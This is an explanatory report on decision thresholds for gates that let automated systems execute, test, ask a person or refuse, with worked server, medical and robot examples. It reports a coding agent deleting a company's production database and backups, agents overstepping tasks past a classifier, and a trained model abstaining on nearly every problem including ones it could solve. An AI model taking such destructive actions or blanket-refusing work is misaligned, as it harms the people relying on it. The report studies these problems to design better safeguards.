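# When an automated system should act, test, ask or refuse: decision rules under uncertainty

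## The choices open to the system and the two ways of being wrong

An automated system that can change things in the world, such as a program with access to a database or a robot with an arm, needs a rule for when to act and when to hold back. Often the system cannot tell whether a proposed action will help or harm. The gate is the part of the system that applies the rule to each proposed action. Such gates are already in daily use. In Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, a classifier checks each command for destructive effects before it runs, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The theory behind gates is much older, and most of it comes from statistics, economics and medicine.

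Suppose an agent that manages a company's servers proposes a change to the live system. A sound change gains the company 10 units of money, or of whatever else its owners value, and a faulty one loses it 90. Leaving the system as it is yields 0. The agent does not know whether this change is sound.

The usual way to compare the options is by expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the change has a 95% chance of being sound, carrying it out is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 units on average, which is better than 0. At 80% the same sum gives −10, so with these stakes an agent that is right 80% of the time does more harm than good on average if nothing stops it.

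### Five responses

The gate can execute the change (carry it out), reject it or abstain. It rejects the change when the evidence is against it, and abstains, taking no action, when the evidence supports no verdict either way. Rejecting and abstaining leave the servers in the same state, and the word "refuse" covers both where the difference does not matter. The difference matters later, because nobody should resubmit a rejected change unaltered, whereas an abstention leaves the question open for better evidence.

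The gate can also postpone the decision in two ways. It can experiment, which means running a test, for instance on a copy of the live system, and using the result to decide whether to execute. Or it can defer, which means handing the decision to a person or asking a person a question before deciding.

Actual gates divide these choices in different ways. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) describes a gate for software agents with four verdicts: execute, reject, experiment and abstain. It rejects an action when the action's effect can be determined from the data but a deliberately cautious estimate of that effect falls below a set minimum. The gate can therefore reject an action whose best estimate is well above zero, if the data are sparse enough to pull the cautious estimate below the minimum. Some of these rejections would count as abstentions under the definitions above.

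*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a gate that returns a doubtful proposal to the agent with an explanation and lets the agent revise it. For actions that change records, the agent gets two such revisions. Whatever it proposes after the second one goes through without another check, so the last resort of this gate is to execute. (By then the feedback has told the agent to answer the user instead of trying again.)

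Deferring can also fail, because people may stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code originally asked the user before running commands by default, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this loss of attention as approval fatigue. Users approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but that figure is hard to interpret by itself because most of the requests are probably harmless.

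The idea that a decision procedure can have outcomes besides yes and no is about eighty years old. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described tests in which, after each observation, the tester accepts the hypothesis, rejects it or makes another observation. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings in machines that read printed characters, and in 1970 he described the general trade-off between errors and rejections. In 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed a probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added a middle range of probabilities in which the doctor should test first. Today's gates apply the same choices to actions that a robot or language model proposes, before they are carried out.

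The terminology has changed over time. Chow uses "rejection" to mean declining to name the character, which this report calls abstention. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) studies when a planner should adopt a policy and uses "abstain" to mean postponing the decision and collecting more data, which this report calls an experiment.

### False execution and missed benefit

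A false execution occurs when the system carries out an action that makes things worse than doing nothing. A missed benefit is the utility lost when the gate refuses a useful action. In the server example, a false execution lowers utility by 90, and the missed benefit is 10.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* pointed out that some details rest on the chatbot's own account and that the company eventually got its data back, but the deletion was still a false execution.

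When a gate refuses a sound change, the company goes without the 10 units of benefit, and nobody finds out unless someone reviews the refusals. An operator who counts only visible accidents will therefore tend to make the gate too strict.

Anthropic measured both errors in Claude Code's two-stage gate, and gu-log (2026) summarises the figures. In a sample of 10,000 actions from real use, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% and the full gate 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its task, the first stage alone let 6.6% through and the full gate 17%. The second stage therefore greatly reduced needless interruptions but let more overreach through. The 17% rate is rough because it represents only nine cases, but the increase is unsurprising, since a gate that becomes more permissive without using better information will wrongly block fewer actions and wrongly allow more.

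By default, agents built on language models lean towards acting. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 paired tasks designed to show whether an agent recognises when not to act. The best model reached 59.5% on the benchmark's paired score, and a model's ability to do ordinary tasks was largely unrelated to its ability to hold back. A more capable agent may therefore need a check before it acts just as much as a weaker one does.

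### Probabilities and error rates

In the server example, the 80% is a prior probability and the 95% is a posterior probability. The prior is the probability that a change is sound before anyone looks at the evidence about that particular change, and the posterior is the probability after taking that evidence into account. Suppose 80 of the last 100 changes of this kind were sound, so the prior is 80%. The agent runs its automatic checks, which pass 95% of sound changes and 20% of faulty ones. Out of 100 changes, 76 are sound and pass, and 4 are faulty and pass. A change that passes therefore has a posterior probability of 76/80, or 95%, of being sound, and the expected utility of executing it rises from −10 to +5. For a change that fails the checks, the posterior is 20%.

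These calculations depend on accurate probabilities. A gate's stated probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 95% of the changes given a 95% probability turn out sound. If only 85% of them do, the gate calculates an expected gain of 5 units per execution while the company loses 5 on average. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule, which declines to answer below a fixed probability, no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors. Today's gates are exposed to the same problem. *Think Before You Act* acknowledges that the model that judges proposals in JevAct is not guaranteed to be calibrated. JevAct counts an answer as a "no" only when that model puts the chance of "yes" at 5% or less, which avoids needless interruptions but lets doubtful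 actions through.

The probability that a particular action is harmful is also easy to confuse with the error rate of the procedure that approved it. Suppose a gate lets through 17% of harmful proposals and blocks 0.4% of sound ones. If one proposal in ten is harmful, then out of 100,000 proposals the gate executes 1,700 harmful ones and 89,640 sound ones, so 1.9% of what it executes is harmful. If one proposal in a thousand is harmful, that share is below 0.02%, even though the gate's error rates are the same.

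For the same reason, a guarantee about a procedure can sound stronger than it is. Rovai proves that, under stated assumptions, the probability that CIVeX executes a proposal and the proposal is harmful stays at or below a chosen level, say 5%. If 950 of 1,000 proposals are harmful and 50 are sound, the gate might execute all 50 sound ones and 5% of the harmful ones, about 48. Nearly half of the executed proposals would then be harmful even though the guarantee held, and at the stakes in the server example the company would have a net loss of about 3,800 units. Rovai notes this limit next to the proof, but the abstract's phrase "per-execute false-execution probability" could be misread as a limit on the share of executed proposals that are harmful.

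Regret measures how much worse a decision is than the best one available to someone who knew the truth. The regrets below are for the server example with a test that costs 1 unit, in a layout taken from Epanomeritakis and Viviano.

| | Execute at once | Refuse at once | Test, then execute | Test, then refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change is sound | 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| The change is faulty | 90 | 0 | 91 | 1 |

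Epanomeritakis and Viviano observe that a rule that minimises the worst possible loss never approves anything, because refusing cannot do worse than 0 and executing always might. A rule based on regret also counts the benefits lost by refusing. Their assessment of testing still leaves out the benefits lost while the test runs. They consider this acceptable when the wait is short compared with the life of the policy, but it would not be acceptable for a server that is losing customers by the hour.

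### What doing nothing costs

So far, we have given leaving the system alone a value of 0. Epanomeritakis and Viviano likewise set welfare under the status quo to zero by convention. This is harmless as long as gain and loss are differences from the status quo. Errors arise when gain and loss are measured from one baseline and inaction from another.

Suppose the server already has a fault that will cause a loss of 20 units if nobody repairs it, and that the total outcome of the proposed repair is 10 if it is sound and −90 if it is not. If the repair has an 80% chance of being sound, executing it still has an expected value of −10, but doing nothing is now worth −20, so the gate should execute. Measured from inaction, the repair gains 30 or loses 70, which gives the same expected advantage of 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = +10. A gate that kept the original gain and loss but scored inaction at 0 would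 have refused the repair and left the fault in place.

In medicine, the outcome of not treating a patient depends on whether the patient has the disease, which is what the doctor is unsure about. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write out Pauker and Kassirer's model with four utilities. Two are for not treating, one for a patient who has the disease and one for a patient who does not. The benefit of treatment is how much better off it leaves the sick patient, and the harm is how much worse off it leaves the healthy one. Setting the utility of not treating to zero for both would leave out that the sick patient may get worse.

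The baseline also affects how good a gate looks in a test. Rovai's benchmark adds the full size of the harm to a gate's score when it refuses a harmful action, and subtracts 0.3 of the benefit when it refuses a useful one. Under that scoring, a gate that refuses everything averages +0.99 per proposal in the harder of the benchmark's two settings, where CIVeX scores +2.23 and an all-knowing gate +2.76. Rovai reports that CIVeX reaches 81% of the all-knowing gate's utility. Measured from the gate that always refuses, CIVeX gains 1.24 of a possible 1.77, or 70%.

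### Whether anyone can undo the action

If an engineer can roll back a faulty change within a minute, the loss falls from 90 units to 5. Executing at an 80% chance of soundness is then worth 8 − 1 = +7 units instead of −10, and it also tests the change. An irreversible action removes both this fallback and the option of waiting. A refused change can usually be reconsidered later with better evidence, though waiting can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient's infection spreads. When the data cannot reveal an action's effect, CIVeX calls for an experiment only if the action is reversible and its cost stays under a set limit. Otherwise, it abstains.

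Judging whether an action is reversible takes care. According to the founder's account in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as its live data, and a single command deleted both with no confirmation prompt. A gate that classed the deletion as reversible because backups existed would have allowed it.

Robots face a harder problem because a broken glass cannot be restored from a backup. In *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) list irreversibility and the limited scope for simulating an action beforehand among five recurring constraints on physical action. Foresight matters more under those conditions, yet only 5 of the 64 benchmarks they examined assess whether a system can anticipate the effects of its actions.

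## Thresholds set by the costs of error

In the server example, executing a change that is sound with probability p is worth 10p − 90(1 − p) units on average, and leaving the system alone is worth 0. The two are equal at p = 0.9, so the gate should execute when the probability is higher and hold back when it is lower. If a sound action gains G and a faulty one loses L, the general formula for this break-even probability is

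p* = L / (L + G).

The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. A change that could gain 1,000 or lose 9,000 has the same break-even probability of 90%. If an engineer can roll back the original change, which cuts the loss to 5 against a gain of 10, the break-even probability falls to 5/15, or 33%. The repair to the already faulty server gains 30 or loses 70 compared with doing nothing, so its break-even probability is 70%, and executing it at 80% was right.

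### The same calculation in other fields

Chow's rule for machines that read characters comes from the same comparison. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a loss of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and c for declining to answer. The machine should decline when its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. In the server example, refusing is 10 units worse than a successful execution and a faulty execution is 100 units worse, so c is 10/100, or 0.1, and the threshold is again 0.9.

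With two possible answers and c = 0.2, the machine gives the first answer when its probability is above 80%, gives the second when that probability is below 20%, and declines in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter once it is clear which side of each threshold it falls on, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. A gate therefore needs its most accurate probabilities near the thresholds.

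Under Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 rule, a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds H / (H + B), where H is the harm of treating a healthy patient and B is the benefit of treating a sick one. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2026), Dominitz and Manski say they believe this work contains the first formal derivations of such thresholds in medicine. They also cite a guideline that recommends considering preventive drugs when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66%. If that figure came from the formula, it would imply that the benefit to a woman who would otherwise develop cancer is about 59 times the harm to one who would not.

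### A middle option with its own cost

Now suppose a senior engineer can review the change before it goes live, always judges it correctly and charges 1 unit. Compared with the best response in each case, executing costs 0 if the change is sound and 90 if it is faulty, refusing costs 10 if it is sound and 0 if it is faulty, and asking costs 1 either way.

Executing has a lower expected loss than asking when 90(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 98.9%. Refusing has a lower expected loss than asking when 10p < 1, which means p < 10%. Between 10% and 98.9%, the gate should ask. A change with a 95% chance of being sound would have gone ahead under the single threshold, with an expected loss of 4.5 units, but it now goes to the engineer, with a loss of 1 unit. As the loss from asking rises, the range for asking shrinks from both ends, and it disappears at 9 units, where both thresholds meet at 90%.

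Asking can also cost different amounts in the two cases. Let it cost a when the action is sound and b when it is faulty, and let M be the missed benefit from refusing a sound action. As long as the first threshold below is higher than the second, the gate should

- execute when p > (L − b) / (L − b + a),
- refuse when p < b / (b + M − a),
- ask in between.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) takes these formulas from Yiyu Yao's theory of three-way decisions, which divides cases into those to accept, those to reject and those to defer. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends Chow's rule in a similar way, with two thresholds that can differ when the two kinds of error have different costs. In 1999 Eric Horvitz proposed expected-utility thresholds for deciding whether software should act for its user, ask first or do nothing. Pauker and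 Kassirer's middle range, where the doctor should test first, is based on the same comparison but allows for the test giving a wrong answer.

### When the probability is wrong

All of these formulas treat p as the true probability. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that nobody knows this probability exactly in practice. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show in *Act or Escalate?* that a constant error in the probabilities has the same effect as moving the threshold. If a gate overstates every probability by 10 points, a 90% threshold lets through changes that have only an 80% chance of being sound. If it understates them by 10 points, it refuses every change that is not certain to be sound.

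Even a small error can change a decision near a threshold. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (Charitos and van der Gaag, 2012) examines a model that estimates the probability of pneumonia in intensive-care patients. For one patient it gave 13.4%, just above the 12% at which the doctor should gather more information instead of withholding treatment. The model assumed that 70% of patients with pneumonia have a raised white blood cell count. If the true figure were below 67.6%, the recommendation would change.

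The best threshold for a faulty model can differ from the one that the costs alone imply, because changing the threshold can sometimes make up for the model's faults. Dominitz and Manski calculated the worst-case regret of several prediction models that could not represent the true probabilities. If the planner knew only that risk never falls as a patient characteristic rises, a well-chosen threshold often brought that regret close to zero. Without that knowledge, the faulty models did far worse than a correct one.

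### A robot gate built on a table of losses

CATWAY is a gate that decides whether a robot controlled by a language model should execute an instruction, ask the person about it (a form of deferring) or refuse it. Derner distinguishes four kinds of instruction. An instruction can be ambiguous, such as "Put a bolt in tray 1" when the robot has three types of bolt. An instruction is infeasible if the robot lacks an object, a location or an ability it needs. It is unsafe if it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without the authority to give it. All other instructions are clear. A loss matrix sets the cost of each response.

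| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are preferences that the robot's operator can change. Asking about an unsafe instruction carries a penalty of 2 because the person may insist and the robot may then comply.

If an instruction is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe, executing costs 20(1 − p) on average and asking costs p + 2(1 − p). The gate executes only when p exceeds 18/19, or about 94.7%. If the alternative to "clear" is "ambiguous", the threshold is 5/6, and if it is "infeasible", the threshold is 2/3. When all four are possible, the gate executes if

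P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe).

For an instruction that is 90% likely to be clear, 6% ambiguous, 2% infeasible and 2% unsafe, the right-hand side is 0.70, so the gate executes it. If 2 percentage points move from ambiguous to unsafe, the right-hand side rises to 0.96 and the gate asks instead.

The gate refuses when 4 × P(infeasible) + 5 × P(unsafe) exceeds 3. If the cost of executing an unsafe instruction rises from 20 to 100, the threshold for executing rises from 18/19 to 98/99. The condition for refusing stays the same, so the robot asks more questions but refuses no more often.

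CATWAY has the language model classify the instruction ten times and then rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk on scales from 0 to 1. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, converts these answers into the probabilities. Derner fitted it to 432 labelled household instructions and kept it unchanged for every test.

The tests used three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step. They covered 441 further household instructions, 181 instructions for two new robots (an assembly arm and a delivery robot) and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home benchmark by other researchers. Derner compared CATWAY with three ways of using the model directly. With the direct prompt, the model chooses whether to execute, ask or refuse. The cost-aware prompt adds the loss matrix. The unguarded agent writes a plan for the robot and executes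 it unless the plan opens with a question or a refusal.

The comparison also included gates fitted to the same household data. One acts on the most probable kind of instruction if that probability passes a single threshold. Another, the conformal set rule, lists the plausible kinds and asks when the list does not determine the response. The table gives the mean loss per instruction across the six model configurations.

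| | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Single threshold | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 |
| Conformal set rule | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Cost-aware prompt | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Unguarded agent | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |
| Direct prompt | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

For comparison, a gate that asked about every household instruction would have a loss of 1.02 per instruction. CATWAY had a significantly lower loss than the three direct uses of the model in all 18 household comparisons, in 9 of 18 with the new robots and in 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV, and its loss was never significantly higher. Its advantage over the two simpler gates did not carry over to the new settings, where the differences were not significant. Losses fell for every method with the new robots, partly because those instructions were easier for the models to classify.

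CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any of the six configurations. In 852 decisions on them, it refused 849 times and asked three times. This is reassuring, but the conformal set rule also executed none, and the cost-aware prompt initially executed four, too few to establish a difference. Even the direct prompt executed only one, so nearly all of CATWAY's improvement came from avoiding less serious mistakes, such as acting on an ambiguous instruction. The trade-off was that the robot did less without asking, as CATWAY executed 72% of the clear household instructions and the direct prompt executed 92%.

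These results warrant caution for several reasons. Derner chose CATWAY from 120 variants using calibration data alone, but defined the variants and the selection rule after seeing test results. Claude Opus 5.5, which belongs to the same family as one of the tested models, drafted the instructions for the new robots, and one person checked them. CATWAY used labelled examples and eleven model calls per decision, while the prompts used no examples and one call. No robot carried out any of the plans, even in simulation. The ranking depends on the loss matrix, since halving the penalty for asking gives the cost-aware prompt a lower loss than CATWAY on TRUST-NAV (0.112 against 0.159).

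### When all ten votes agree

The ten classifications work as votes. On the calibration data, all ten agreed for between 74% and 98% of instructions, depending on the model configuration. Unanimous votes can still be wrong, so a gate that relies on votes alone adds a small constant, ν, to the count for each of the four kinds. After ten votes for "clear", the probability of "clear" is (10 + ν) / (10 + 4ν), and the probability of each other kind is ν / (10 + 4ν).

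With these values, the condition for executing becomes 10 + ν > 25ν, or ν < 5/12. The gate therefore executes every instruction with ten votes for "clear" if the fitted constant ν is below 5/12, and asks about all of them if it is above. When nearly all votes are unanimous, the gate is in effect a fixed lookup table, and whether the robot ever acts depends on ν.

Fitting the constant to the household data gave 0.447 for Gemma without reasoning and 0.562 for Haiku without reasoning. Both values are above 5/12 (about 0.417), and neither of these vote-only gates executed any clear instruction in any test. This was defensible for Gemma in the household test, where 38 of its 199 unanimous votes for "clear" were wrong. With the new robots, all 42 of its unanimous "clear" votes were right, but the gate still asked about every one. It lost 0.271 per instruction, while the direct prompt lost 0.094.

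If the fitting procedure had chosen 0.398, the next lower value it considered, Gemma's gate would have lost only 0.039. When Derner repeatedly resampled the calibration data, Gemma's constant exceeded 5/12 in 51% of the samples, so chance largely determined whether this gate would ever act. Adding the ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk solved the problem. With the new robots, CATWAY executed 89% to 100% of the instructions with ten votes for "clear", depending on the configuration.

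### Telling the model what errors cost

A simpler method is to tell a language model the costs and let it decide, as Derner's cost-aware prompt did. That prompt had significantly higher losses than CATWAY on household instructions. In the other settings, the difference was not significant for four of the six configurations, including all three with reasoning. The other two, Haiku and Luna without reasoning, did significantly worse than CATWAY in every setting.

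Earlier models responded less well. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) told six models from 2024 how many points they would get for a correct answer, a wrong answer or a refusal on multiple-choice questions. When a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, refusing was always best, but the models refused only 6–42% of a set of graduate-level science questions. Offered a gamble with the same payoffs and no question to answer, they refused 93–99% of the time. They could evidently compare payoffs, but failed to do so while also answering a question.

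Wu and colleagues then split the task into separate calls for answering, estimating confidence and weighing the payoffs. When a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, splitting the task raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31, still below the 0 that refusing every question would have scored. When a correct answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, splitting the task lowered the average from 0.40 to 0.36 because the models refused questions worth attempting.

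*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, responded even less to the stated penalty for an error. A correct answer earned 1 point and the penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100, which put the break-even probability between 9% and 99%. The models abstained about equally often across that range. When the researchers, rather than the models, applied the break-even threshold to the models' stated confidence, scores under high penalties on a very hard exam improved for all ten models reported.

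All ten models still scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They were far too confident. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points. An external threshold makes a system take the penalty for errors into account, but it cannot correct poor probabilities.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave models an accuracy figure for each prediction, which removed most of the need to estimate probabilities. The models then chose between acting on the prediction and deferring to a person. Without information about costs, some models acted when the accuracy was only a little above 50%, while others usually deferred even above 90%. The researchers then told the models that an error cost four times as much as deferring, which puts the correct threshold at 75%. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly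 in 62.0% of cases without the cost information, 63.9% with it and 78.8% when it could also reason at length. The figures for GPT-5-mini were 64.7%, 75.8% and 87.1%.

Training Qwen on worked calculations of expected cost raised its share of correct choices to nearly 100%, even on a kind of decision that was not in its training data. But when the prompt omitted the accuracy figure, Qwen made one up, and the share of correct choices fell to about 84%.

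A rise in abstention does not show that a model is following the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although models following the threshold would have abstained more. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was correct.

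There is also evidence that models use their own confidence to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that four larger models tended to abstain when their confidence was low. In one of them, Gemma 3 27B, artificially increasing the internal signal for confidence made it abstain less often. The models also abstained more when told to use a higher threshold, but they did not apply it exactly. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. The prompt in that part of the study told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence and compare it with the threshold. These explicit steps and the models' size may both explain why they responded more to the threshold than Moon's models did.

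Penalizing errors during training can make a model abstain on almost every question, not just those it is unsure about. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a scoring rule gives a model a reason to abstain when it is unsure but doesn't give it an estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems. Before training, about 70% of the model's answers were correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of about 9 for an error, close to the ratio in the server example, it learned to abstain on at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. When the penalty was below the break-even point for its average accuracy, it kept answering almost everything.

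A threshold outside the model avoids these problems, but its designer still needs a suitable measure of confidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), the confidence that models stated in words was a much better predictor of whether they would go on to answer than of whether they were right. Calibrated probabilities taken from the model's output were more closely tied to correctness.

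Calibration may also fail to carry over to new questions. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true and calibrated the probability it gave to "yes". When the calibration and test questions were the same, an external threshold of 50% clearly did better than offering the "I abstain" option. But when calibration used one set of trivia questions and the test used another, an external threshold of 75% did worse than offering that option.

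## When a test is worth its price

A gate that cannot rely on its current probability can often get a better one by running a test. The senior engineer in the earlier example charged 1 unit and was never wrong, but most tests are sometimes wrong. A test is worth running only if its result is likely to improve the gate's decision by more than the test costs.

That expected improvement is the value of information. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the calculation in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard took it up in *Information Value Theory* (1966). For each possible result of the test, the gate works out which action would then be best and what that action would be worth. It averages these values, weighting each by the probability of the result, and subtracts the value of the best action available without the test. If a stands for an action, o for a test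 result and U for utility,

value of information = E_o[ max_a E(U | a, o) ] − max_a E(U | a).

The gate should run the test if this value exceeds the price.

A test is worth nothing if the gate would take the same action whatever the result. Suppose an exercise test would put a patient's probability of heart disease at 98% if abnormal and 76% if normal, and treatment is the better choice above 50%. The doctor will treat the patient either way, so the test has no value for this decision, even though the two probabilities are 22 points apart. The MSD Manual's *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* likewise advises doctors to test only if the result will affect the patient's care now or later.

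Information never has negative value for a gate that maximises expected utility, because the gate can ignore it, though a risk limit can change this. A test may still not be worth running once you count its price, the time it takes and any damage it might do.

### A test for the server change

Suppose the agent can try its change on a copy of the live system. Testing lowers the payoff by 1 unit. The test passes 90% of sound changes and 10% of faulty ones. As before, a sound change gains 10 units and a faulty one loses 90.

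If 100 changes each have an 80% chance of being sound, the gate without the test refuses them all and gains nothing. With the test, 72 sound changes and 2 faulty ones pass. Executing those 74 gains 720 units and loses 180. Subtracting 1 unit for each of the 100 tests leaves 440 units, or 4.4 per change. The value of information is the gain before that subtraction, which is 5.4 units per change.

For any probability p that the change is sound, testing and then following the result is worth

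0.9p × 10 − 0.1(1 − p) × 90 − 1 = 18p − 10.

Refusing at once is worth 0, so testing is better when p exceeds 10/18, or about 0.556. Executing at once is worth 100p − 90, so it beats testing when p exceeds 80/82, or about 0.976. The gate should refuse below 0.556, test between the two values and execute above 0.976.

| Chance the change is sound | Refuse at once | Execute at once | Test and follow the result |
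|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | −50 | −2.8 |
| 80% | 0 | −10 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 0 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 99% | 0 | 9 | 7.8 |

At 40%, a pass would raise the probability only to 86%, below the 90% needed to execute. At 99%, a failure would lower it only to 92%, so the gate would still execute. In both cases, even a free test would be worthless. A free test would be useful between 50% and 98.8%, and the price of 1 unit narrows that range slightly. At the same price, asking the engineer who never makes mistakes was worthwhile from 10% upwards, so the test's errors rule it out for many doubtful changes.

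The test is most valuable at the break-even probability of 90%, where the decision is hardest. It is worth 7.2 units there before subtracting its price, so at any higher price there is no longer a middle range of probabilities where testing is the best choice.

A change with a 95% chance of being sound should now go through the test first, which raises its expected value from 5 units to 7.1. But this figure assumes that the test catches 90% of the faulty changes that reach it. If the change is rated at 95% because it passed automatic checks, and the new test mostly repeats those checks, the test will catch few of the faults they missed.

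### Testing thresholds in medicine

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer derived the same two boundaries for doctors. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. As before, H is the harm of treating a healthy patient and B the benefit of treating a sick one. R is the risk or cost of the test. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of sick patients the test detects, and specificity, Sp, is the share of healthy patients it clears. The thresholds are

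- testing threshold = [(1 − Sp)H + R] / [(1 − Sp)H + Se × B],
- test-treatment threshold = [Sp × H − R] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se)B].

With the server's figures (H = 90, B = 10, R = 1 and 90% for both kinds of accuracy), these formulas again give 0.556 and 0.976.

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* applies this approach to tuberculosis, where doctors often have to rely on an imperfect final test. Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit of treating a sick patient (B = 9) is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one (H = 1). Without a test, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 10%. With a test that detects 80% of cases, clears 95% of healthy patients and carries a risk of 0.05 on the same scale, the testing threshold is 1.4% and the test-treatment threshold is 32.7%.

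A doctor treats patients whose probability of tuberculosis is above 10%. For a patient at 20%, a positive test raises the probability to 80% and a negative one lowers it to 5%, so the result determines whether the doctor treats. For a patient at 40%, a negative result still leaves a probability of 12.3%. The doctor would treat that patient either way, so the test would only add risk.

Both formulas assume that the test has a fixed sensitivity and specificity. But many tests produce a number, and someone has to choose the level that counts as positive. According to Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, the best level depends on how likely the disease was before the test, and ignoring this leads doctors to test too little. If the disease is unlikely, for instance, the doctor can require a higher reading before treating. This makes false positives rarer, so a positive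 result can justify treatment when a positive at the usual level would not. The same applies to a gate that reduces a measured error rate to "pass" or "fail" at a fixed level.

### The A-value: a break-even price without a prior

Using any of these thresholds requires a prior probability, which a planner may not have for a new kind of action. Epanomeritakis and Viviano have a method that needs only an estimate of the action's effect and the estimate's standard error (the typical size of its random error). They designed it for public policies, but it would also suit a gate with trial data and no track record.

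In the model's first stage, a study gives an unbiased estimate of how much better or worse the policy is than the status quo, after the cost of carrying it out. The planner can then adopt the policy, reject it or pay c for a second, independent study. After a second study, the planner must decide, and adopts the policy if the precision-weighted average of the two estimates is above zero.

If the policy's true effect has size d, in either direction, the planner's expected regret is

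d × (probability of a wrong final decision) + c × (probability of running the second study).

The planner does not know d. With a prior, the planner could average the regret over the possible values of d, but studies from other places may be a poor guide to this policy. Epanomeritakis and Viviano therefore choose the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, an approach known as minimax regret. The worst case is a moderate effect, because a wrong decision about a tiny effect does little harm and a very large effect is hard to miss.

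The resulting rule uses a single cutoff, τ. The planner adopts the policy if the estimate is at least τ standard errors above zero, rejects it if the estimate is at least τ standard errors below zero, and otherwise runs the second study. The more the second study costs, the lower the cutoff, and the weaker the evidence on which the planner should act.

The A-value, short for abstention value, expresses this rule as a limit on the cost of the second study. It is the cost at which the cutoff falls to the strength of the existing evidence. If the second study costs less than the A-value, the planner should run it. Otherwise, the planner should decide at once, adopting the policy if the estimate is positive and rejecting it if not.

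For a second study as precise as the first, the A-value is about a fifth of the standard error when the estimate is close to zero. It falls to 0.15% of the standard error when the estimate is 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance at the 5% level. A planner who insists on that level therefore acts as if more data cost almost nothing. If the second study could reveal the true effect exactly, the corresponding cost would be 7% of the standard error.

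### Forty-two cash-transfer programmes

Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied the A-value to 42 evaluations of programmes that give people money without conditions. The outcome was a household's monthly consumption for every $100 transferred. To express the A-values in dollars, they assumed a $10 million programme whose benefits last a year, and follow-up studies as precise as the originals.

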